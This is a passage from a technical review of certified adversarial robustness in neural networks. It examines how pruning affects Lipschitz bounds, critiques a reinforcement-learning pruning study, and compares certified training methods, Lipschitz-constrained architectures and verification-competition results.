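Pruning can also make a single matrix more sensitive. The matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] turns the vector (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) and stretches every vector by a factor of 1.414. If pruning replaces the −1 with 0, the output becomes (x₁ + x₂, x₁). The vector (0.85, 0.53), of length 1, then becomes (1.38, 0.85), of length 1.618. Before pruning, the second output stayed small whenever the two inputs moved together and made the first output large, but pruning removes this compensation.

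| Example | Quantity | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = h₁ − h₂ | True Lipschitz constant | 0 | 1 |
| f(x) = h₁ − h₂ | Interval radius of the output | 2ε | ε |
| f(x) = h₁ − h₂ | L̃ | 2 | 1.414 |
| 2 × 2 matrix | Spectral norm | 1.414 | 1.618 |
| 2 × 2 matrix | Largest row sum of absolute values | 2 | 2 |
| 2 × 2 matrix | Frobenius norm | 2 | 1.732 |

A theorem stated in terms of spectral norms would therefore be false. Pedley and colleagues avoid this problem by using different norms, under which the matrix's contribution to L̃ falls from 2 to 1.732. But this only ensures that the bound does not rise, and the pruned matrix still stretches some vectors more than the original did.

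The increase has no limit as the matrix grows. *Cut norm discontinuity of triangular truncation of graphons* (Mishura, 2021) considers a matrix with the entry 1/(i − j) in row i and column j, and zeros on the diagonal. Its spectral norm is at most π at any size. Setting every entry on one side of the diagonal to zero raises the norm to at least 0.8 ln n for n rows, or about 5.5 for a thousand rows. Ordinary pruning is unlikely to remove exactly this pattern of weights, so increases in real networks may be much smaller.

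Pedley and colleagues also derive a sharper bound from how quickly the network's output changes near the observed state, and acknowledge that pruning can increase it. In the first example, that rate rises from 0 to 1.

A fall in L̃ is limited evidence because L̃ is far above the true Lipschitz constant and could fall a long way without any change in the network's real sensitivity. L̃ is even looser than the product of spectral norms. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that this product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest rate of change they observed.

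### Why retraining breaks the guarantee

The theorem compares a network with a copy in which some weights are set to zero and the others are unchanged, so it does not cover networks that are retrained after pruning. Suppose a neuron adds two identical features, each with a weight of 1. Deleting one weight reduces the Frobenius norm of the pair from 1.41 to 1. Retraining can restore the neuron's old output by doubling the remaining weight, which raises the norm to 2, higher than before pruning.

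Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that L̃ can grow during training, so robustness may not rise steadily. They say pruning counteracts this growth. The growth can be large. In an unpruned network with hidden layers of 256 neurons, Khromov and Singh found that the product of spectral norms increased 66-fold during training and the largest observed rate of change increased 63-fold.

Theory also gives a reason to expect larger weights in a smaller network that must still fit its data. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) conjectures that a two-layer network with k neurons that fits n random data points has a Lipschitz constant of at least some fixed multiple of √(n/k). This minimum would double with a quarter of the neurons. The paper proves a weaker version, in which an upper bound based on spectral norms replaces the Lipschitz constant. *A Universal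 Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves for a broad class of models and data that fitting the data smoothly takes d times as many parameters as merely fitting it, where d is the number of input coordinates. These results are consistent with Theorem 3.1 because the theorem does not require the pruned network to fit the data, and so it covers even the case where deleting every weight makes L̃ zero and the policy useless.

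A second theorem in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* accounts for this drawback. It bounds the gap between the pruned policy's performance under attack and a chosen comparison policy's performance without one. The bound is the sum of the original policy's shortfall from the comparison policy without an attack, a penalty that grows with the size of the deleted weights, and the robustness term α · c · L̃ · ε. Pruning lowers the last term but adds the penalty, so the bound itself can get worse.

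### Experiments on simulated robots

Pedley and colleagues tested pruning on hopper (a one-legged robot), walker2d (a two-legged robot) and halfcheetah (a two-legged runner). They trained the policies with PPO, a standard algorithm, and in the main experiments added Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in the action probabilities under perturbation. They began pruning after the first quarter of training and pruned gradually as training continued, so the theorem does not apply to the comparison between the final pruned and dense networks.

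Magnitude pruning was compared with three other ways of choosing which weights to remove. Random pruning ignores the weights' values. A variant of magnitude pruning that uses the straight-through estimator (STE) passes gradient updates through the pruning mask. Saliency pruning uses gradients to estimate how much removing each weight would change the loss.

The attacks could change each normalised observation by up to 0.075 for hopper, 0.05 for walker2d and 0.15 for halfcheetah. One attack perturbs observations at random. The value-guided attack looks for an observation with a low value under the policy's own value estimate. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) changes the action probabilities as much as possible. Robust Sarsa learns a separate estimate of each action's long-term value and uses it to steer the policy towards bad actions.

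According to the main text, hopper's reward under attack rose until about 40% of the weights were removed, after which its performance without an attack deteriorated. Halfcheetah maintained its performance without an attack until about 70% were removed, while walker2d's reward under attack rose at first and collapsed beyond 50%. Removing 40% to 60% of hopper's weights raised its reward under the MAD and Robust Sarsa attacks by several hundred points. For scale, an ordinary unpruned hopper policy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments earned 3,168 points without an attack and 733 under the strongest one.

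The results in the appendix follow a less regular pattern. For each method, the table below shows the sparsity with the best average of performance with and without an attack. The figures in brackets are the reward without an attack and the average reward under attack, both relative to the dense network.

| Robot | Magnitude | Magnitude, STE | Random | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% (1.00, 1.26) | 90% (0.95, 1.22) | 90% (1.00, 1.33) | 85% (1.00, 1.28) |
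| Walker2d | 70% (1.33, 1.24) | 70% (0.90, 0.90) | 30% (1.29, 1.37) | 30% (1.20, 1.13) |
| Halfcheetah | 90% (1.02, 1.23) | 50% (1.01, 1.28) | 85% (0.90, 1.35) | 85% (0.99, 1.26) |

The main text gives the best sparsity as 30–50% for hopper and walker2d and 50–70% for halfcheetah, but only four of the twelve entries fall in these ranges. It also describes magnitude pruning as the most stable method and random pruning as the least reliable, but random pruning has the highest average reward under attack for all three robots. Choosing the best sparsity from the same results makes pruning look better, as it did in the 2022 experiments on classifiers.

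Pedley and colleagues cite the worst of the five training runs as evidence that the gains do not depend on lucky seeds. In seven of twelve cases, however, the pruned networks' worst-run reward under attack was below the dense baseline, and for walker2d with STE it was 22% of the baseline. Some shortfall would be normal if the baseline is an average over runs, but these figures hardly confirm a consistent gain.

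Pruning helped less against the value-guided attack. Pedley and colleagues suggest that weaknesses to specific inputs remain, but the attack itself may be poor. Zhang and colleagues had pointed out that a low value for the false observation does not mean that the resulting action is bad in the true state. Their version of this attack reduced an ordinary walker2d policy's reward only from 4,620 to 4,589, while Robust Sarsa reduced it to 914.

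A higher reward under attack can also come from a policy that is better at its task. With magnitude pruning, walker2d's ordinary reward rose by 33% and its reward under attack by 24%, so the gap between them probably widened. Pruning is known to help reinforcement learning even without an attacker. *In Value-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Pruned Network Is a Good Network* (Obando Ceron and colleagues, 2024) reports large performance gains from gradual magnitude pruning. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* finds that deleting random weights once, before training, lets larger networks perform better, which may help explain the good results of random pruning here.

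Pedley and colleagues describe gains of up to 25% in "certified robustness", but they report only rewards under particular attacks, which do not certify robustness.

### What carries over to classifiers

Pruning cannot increase L̃ in a feedforward classifier either, since that part of the proof concerns only the weights. But a classifier's certificate also depends on its margin, which pruning can reduce. With L̃ as the Lipschitz bound, the certified ℓ2 radius is the margin divided by √2 L̃. For example, a margin of 1.0 and an L̃ of 2 give a radius of 0.35. If pruning lowers L̃ to 1.5 and the margin to 0.6, the radius falls to 0.28.

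Pruning can also destroy a classifier's actual robustness. The earlier network with two identical neurons, whose outputs a and b are always equal and lie between 0 and 0.35, provides an example if its margin is 0.2 + a − b. The margin is then 0.2 for every input. Deleting the weight on a leaves 0.2 − b, which is 0.05 at the unperturbed input but −0.15 in the worst case. Pruning therefore halves the width of the interval for the margin but introduces an adversarial example.

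Experiments on adversarially trained classifiers also show robustness falling at high sparsity. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier theorem that sparsity lowers an upper bound on a classifier's expected local Lipschitz constant. But in its tests of a large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, raising the share of weights removed from 90% to 95% reduced accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 49.92% to 45.61%. Adding a penalty to the training raised accuracy to 54.09% at 90% sparsity and 53.54% at 95%.

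Feng and colleagues attribute the fall to the weight matrices' condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. Heavy pruning can make this ratio infinite by leaving a row or column of zeros. But if a matrix maps some input directions to zero, changes in those directions don't affect its output, so a high ratio need not mean a fragile network. Their penalty also depends on the overall size of the weights. Halving every weight in a layer would reduce the penalty but leave the condition number unchanged, so the improvement may just come from smaller weights.

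## The architectures compared on common benchmarks

Researchers have tested many of these image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 or 8/255, so these two settings allow the broadest comparison. It excludes the rule-based systems, patch defences and logic-gate networks because their certificates cover other kinds of change. A classifier that withstands any sticker in one corner may fail when every pixel changes slightly, and vice versa.

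An ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ certificate, but usually a weak one. The conversion divides the radius by the square root of the number of coordinates, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255, the largest in a common series of tests, therefore covers an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255, and covering 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 443/255. Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255. A joint ranking of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results would mostly reflect the norm for which each network was designed.

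*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, a certified training method for ordinary ReLU networks, and collects most of the recent results below. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) proposes a similar method, CC-DIST. SortNet, a network from 2022, is designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its certificate can be computed from the margin in a single run. A dash marks a missing figure. The first table is for ε = 2/255.

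| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certificate | Test images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 2026 competition | – | 66.04% | Branch and bound | 10,000 | Limit 1,000 s |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | Branch and bound | 10,000 | 26 s |
| CACTUS, 70% of weights pruned | 79.30% | 64.74% | Branch and bound | – | – |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | Branch and bound | 10,000 | – |
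| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | Margin | 10,000 | One run |
| Interval training | 67.49% | 55.99% | Branch and bound | 10,000 | – |
| Linearity grafting and pruning | 76.29% | 52.50% | Branch and bound | 1,000 | Limit 300 s |
| Small network, pruned | 62.2% | 51.2% | Branch and bound | 200 | Limit 300 s |
| Binarised (EEV) | 47.35% | 30.49% | SAT solver | 10,000 | 0.18 s |
| Certification and core networks | 90.1% | 27.5% | Selector and network proofs | – | – |

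The second is for ε = 8/255.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certificate | Test images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | Margin | 10,000 | One run |
| ℓ∞-distance network | – | 40.06% | Margin | 10,000 | One run |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Branch and bound | 10,000 | 3.6 s |
| CC-DIST | 55.13% | 35.52% | Branch and bound | 10,000 | – |
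| Interval training | 48.51% | 35.28% | Branch and bound | 10,000 | – |
| CACTUS, 50% of weights pruned | 52.18% | 34.74% | Branch and bound | – | – |
| Small network, pruned | 39.0% | 31.5% | Branch and bound | 200 | Limit 300 s |
| Robust boosted trees | 41.5% | 25.3% | Tree bounds | – | – |
| Binarised (EEV) | 35.00% | 22.55% | SAT solver | 10,000 | 0.18 s |
| Linearity grafting | 46.76% | 14.90% | Branch and bound | 1,000 | Limit 300 s |

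The times for AD-CERT are totals of about three days and ten hours, divided by 10,000 images. The rows also differ in network size, training and hardware, so the table compares complete systems and does not isolate the effect of each architecture. Certified accuracy alone can mislead, since the pair of networks has the lowest certified accuracy at 2/255 but the highest standard accuracy in the table.

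### Networks that compute distances

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the usual weighted sum with a distance. Each neuron stores a vector w and a number b, and outputs

max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

where the maximum is over all input coordinates. Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.4), w is (0.2, 0.9) and b is 0. The differences are 0.3 and 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. A perturbation with ε = 0.1 changes each difference by at most 0.1, so the output stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The ordinary neuron x₁ − x₂ + 0.05 can change by 0.2 under the same perturbation, because the changes in its two inputs add up.

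The same holds for every later layer, which is why a margin above 2ε certifies an input.

This is a special case of a rule that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give for any ℓp norm. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L in that norm, the certified radius is

margin / (2^(1/q) × L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For p = 2, q is also 2 and the divisor is √2 L, as in the ℓ2 certificate. For p = ∞, q is 1 and the divisor is 2L.

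The restriction still allows robust classifiers. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build a two-layer network with perfect certified accuracy on its training data. Each hidden neuron stores one training image and outputs the input's distance from it. The second layer scores each class by the negative distance to its nearest stored image. At a training image, the correct class scores 0. If images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, every other class scores below −2r, so the margin certifies a radius of r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times 8/255.

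By contrast, no ReLU network can achieve this with interval proofs, even on certain datasets of three points. However, the construction is a nearest-neighbour classifier that memorises its training set. Such classifiers do badly on new CIFAR-10 images, so the theorem does not predict high test accuracy.

The first ℓ∞-distance networks were also hard to train. Only the coordinate with the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so most gradients are zero. The 2021 training method therefore started with ℓp distances, which depend on all coordinates, and raised p from 8 to about 1,000. But a layer of ℓp neurons with d inputs can magnify an ℓ∞ perturbation by a factor of d^(1/p). For six layers with 5,120 neurons each, the total factor is about 600 at p = 8 and 1.05 at p = 1,000. A large margin early in training therefore did not indicate robustness. By the end of training, only 1.62% of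 training images had reached the target margin.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues changed the loss so that it first rewards correct classification, then shifts towards rewarding a sufficient margin as p grows. With the same architecture, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%. The original paper's best result, 35.42%, had required a small conventional network on top. Better training thus contributed more than most of the architectural changes in the tables.

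SortNet, which also uses ℓ∞-distance functions, improved the result only slightly, to 40.39%. It outperforms ReLU networks at this radius partly because it is more robust and partly because its robustness is easier to prove. AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, is 36.69%, 3.7 points below SortNet's certified accuracy. De Palma leaves this radius out of a review of progress in training ReLU networks because Lipschitz-based methods are the ["unquestioned state-of-the-art"] there.

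At 2/255 the order reverses, with AD-CERT's certified accuracy 8.1 points higher than SortNet's and its standard accuracy 11.5 points higher. SortNet's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between its certified accuracy of 56.94% and its standard accuracy of 67.72%, so part of its deficit may come from a loose certificate. AD-CERT's settings suggest another reason. Its training loss gives the interval bound a weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so a ReLU network apparently needs little restriction to be provable at the smaller radius but much more at the larger one, where it loses its advantage in flexibility.

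### Certified training in 2026

AD-CERT trains a network, the student, with the help of a second network of the same design, the teacher, which has already had adversarial training. The loss is

(1 − α) × D + α × I,

where I is the loss computed from interval bounds, and D measures how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the original image. Ordinary adversarial training would replace D with a loss based on the correct label alone, which always falls further if the correct class's lead grows. With a teacher, the best lead is finite. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, D is smallest when the student's score for "cat" is ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08, above its score for "dog". Melis and colleagues suggest that this gives a smoother training objective, though they do not test that explanation separately.

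The table shows how certified training changes the network. For the teacher networks, the verifier could not prove robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

| Radius and network | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| 2/255, student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255, teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
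| 8/255, student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The students are easier to verify but probably less robust than their teachers. A perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points to the students' certified accuracy at 2/255 and 0.9 at 8/255, so further progress on these networks has to come mainly from making them more robust.

The improvement over earlier training methods is small. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.48 points above CC-DIST's published figure at 2/255 and 0.32 points above it at 8/255. Melis and colleagues also report a 5.40-point gain at 2/255, but over their own rerun of CC-DIST, which reached 59.80% instead of the published 64.60%. They used AD-CERT's settings and teacher for both methods, and acknowledge that tuning CC-DIST might narrow the gap.

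At 8/255, AD-CERT's result ranged from 35.21% to 35.84% depending only on the teacher, and CC-DIST's published 35.52% falls within that range. Over three random seeds, AD-CERT averaged 35.78%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, while Melis and colleagues' rerun of CC-DIST averaged 34.68%. This makes a real advantage for AD-CERT more likely, but the comparison again depends on how well they tuned CC-DIST.

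AD-CERT is also not clearly the best at 2/255, because one network in the 2026 competition was certified on 66.04% of images. The competition allowed up to 1,000 seconds for each proof, while Melis and colleagues stopped branch and bound after 400, so the small difference could come from the verifier. Among pruned networks, CACTUS comes within 0.34 points of AD-CERT at this radius. Pruned networks can therefore reach high certified accuracy, but none leads either table.

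### Larger networks and smaller ones

Pruning raised the certified accuracy of some small ReLU networks, while recent work on Lipschitz-constrained networks reports gains from making them much larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains such networks with up to two billion parameters for ℓ2 robustness.

Their design relies on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors and so leave ℓ2 distances unchanged. A layer that shrank distances would also have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but it would reduce the margin unnecessarily. If each of 32 layers shrank the difference between two images by 10%, only 3.4% of it would remain at the output.

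A LipNeXt block mixes the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel so that neighbouring positions can interact, and then undoes the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shifts replace convolutions because a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the channel and, if the weight is −1, changes its sign.

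Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain orthogonal weight matrices. The first adds a penalty to the loss, which pushes the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second uses a formula to turn unrestricted parameters into orthogonal matrices, and training has to evaluate this formula at every step. The third, which LipNeXt uses, rotates one orthogonal matrix into another at each update. In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues approximate this rotation to save time and correct the accumulated error once per epoch.

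The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for 32-layer networks. The last three columns show certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

| Parameters | Generated training images | Standard accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
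| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without additional data, the larger network is better at the smallest radius and worse at the two larger ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding images from a generative model raised certified accuracy at the largest radius by 11.6 points, a much larger gain than the one from doubling the network afterwards.

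Size helped more consistently on ImageNet, which has many more images. On 400 of its classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers brought no further gain. On all 1,000 classes, enlarging the network from one to two billion parameters raised it from 21.1% to 22.4%.

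Hu and colleagues also report a gain of eight points over earlier work at this radius, but the earlier network had only 51 million parameters. At 36/255, their two-billion-parameter network certified 41.2% of images. BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% with the same data and 40.7% with generated images, so better data again closed most of the gap to a far larger network.

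These results are compatible with the gains from pruning because network size affects the certificates differently. In LipNeXt, the Lipschitz bound stays at 1 however many neurons the network has, and the certificate still takes a single run. Extra parameters can therefore help the network fit its data with larger margins without loosening the proof. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it.

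In a ReLU network, each added neuron may be unstable and each added weight can widen the interval bounds. Of the two 2026 competition networks, the wider one had more than twice as many undecided images and a lower certified accuracy. Size can still help ReLU networks, however. In Sehwag and colleagues' experiments, the larger dense network had the higher certified accuracy under interval bounds, and it kept that lead after 95% of its weights were pruned.

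Pruning can invalidate the certificate of a Lipschitz-constrained network. The matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]]/√2 is orthogonal, so its spectral norm is 1. Replacing the −1 with zero raises the norm to 1.144. If the margin is unchanged, the certified radius based on this bound falls by 13%, and a program that still assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 could issue a false certificate. Removing whole rows or columns avoids this problem because it cannot increase the spectral norm.

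### What general verifiers can handle

If general verifiers could prove robustness quickly for any network, there would be less reason to restrict the architecture. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports the performance these verifiers had reached. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on selected benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
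|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
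| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

These shares are not certified accuracies. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the ResNet and transformer benchmarks, and removed images whose robustness a simple method could already prove. For the transformers, it also removed images on which an attack succeeded. In some VGG-16 questions, the attacker could change only one pixel, which helps explain how a verifier could handle a network with 138 million parameters. Verifying the collision-avoidance networks originally took from seconds to days, but three tools have since answered every question within 116 seconds each.

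Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, but a verifier needs bounds only within one perturbation set, so it can certify inputs for which a Lipschitz certificate is unavailable. The transformers in these results had only two or three layers, however, and the radius was 1/255. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

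At least 19 of NNV's answers on CIFAR-100 were wrong. It declared 190 of the 200 cases robust, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, and at most ten of those can be among the cases that NNV left open. The main scoring gave NNV no penalty and ranked it first on this benchmark. A second scoring, which allowed for tiny rounding differences, penalised it for exactly 19 answers. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

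The competition provides little evidence that easy-to-verify architectures are faster to verify in practice, since it awarded no bonus for speed. The structure of two-level lattice networks allows fast, specialised verification algorithms, but five general tools also answered all 32 questions in time. One of the five was SobolBox, which relies on sampling and cannot prove robustness. The networks have only two inputs, so they may have been too easy to reveal an advantage.

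The binarised networks show no advantage either. They recognised 82% to 96% of German traffic signs, but the robustness questions covered only three images per network, each at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 (presumably brightness levels). Only two of the 45 questions stayed undecided, so at least seven of the nine at the smallest radius had counterexamples. The benchmark's description mentions no robust training, and the networks may have had almost no robustness to prove.

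On CIFAR-10, EEV took about 0.18 seconds per image, roughly 150 times faster than AD-CERT at 2/255 and 20 times faster at 8/255, though on different hardware. It certified less than half as many images as AD-CERT at 2/255 and less than two-thirds as many at 8/255. Interval bounds on ReLU networks had already given fast certificates for more images than EEV. SortNet needs only one run and certified 40.39% at 8/255, so it has both the fastest certificate and the highest certified accuracy at that radius.
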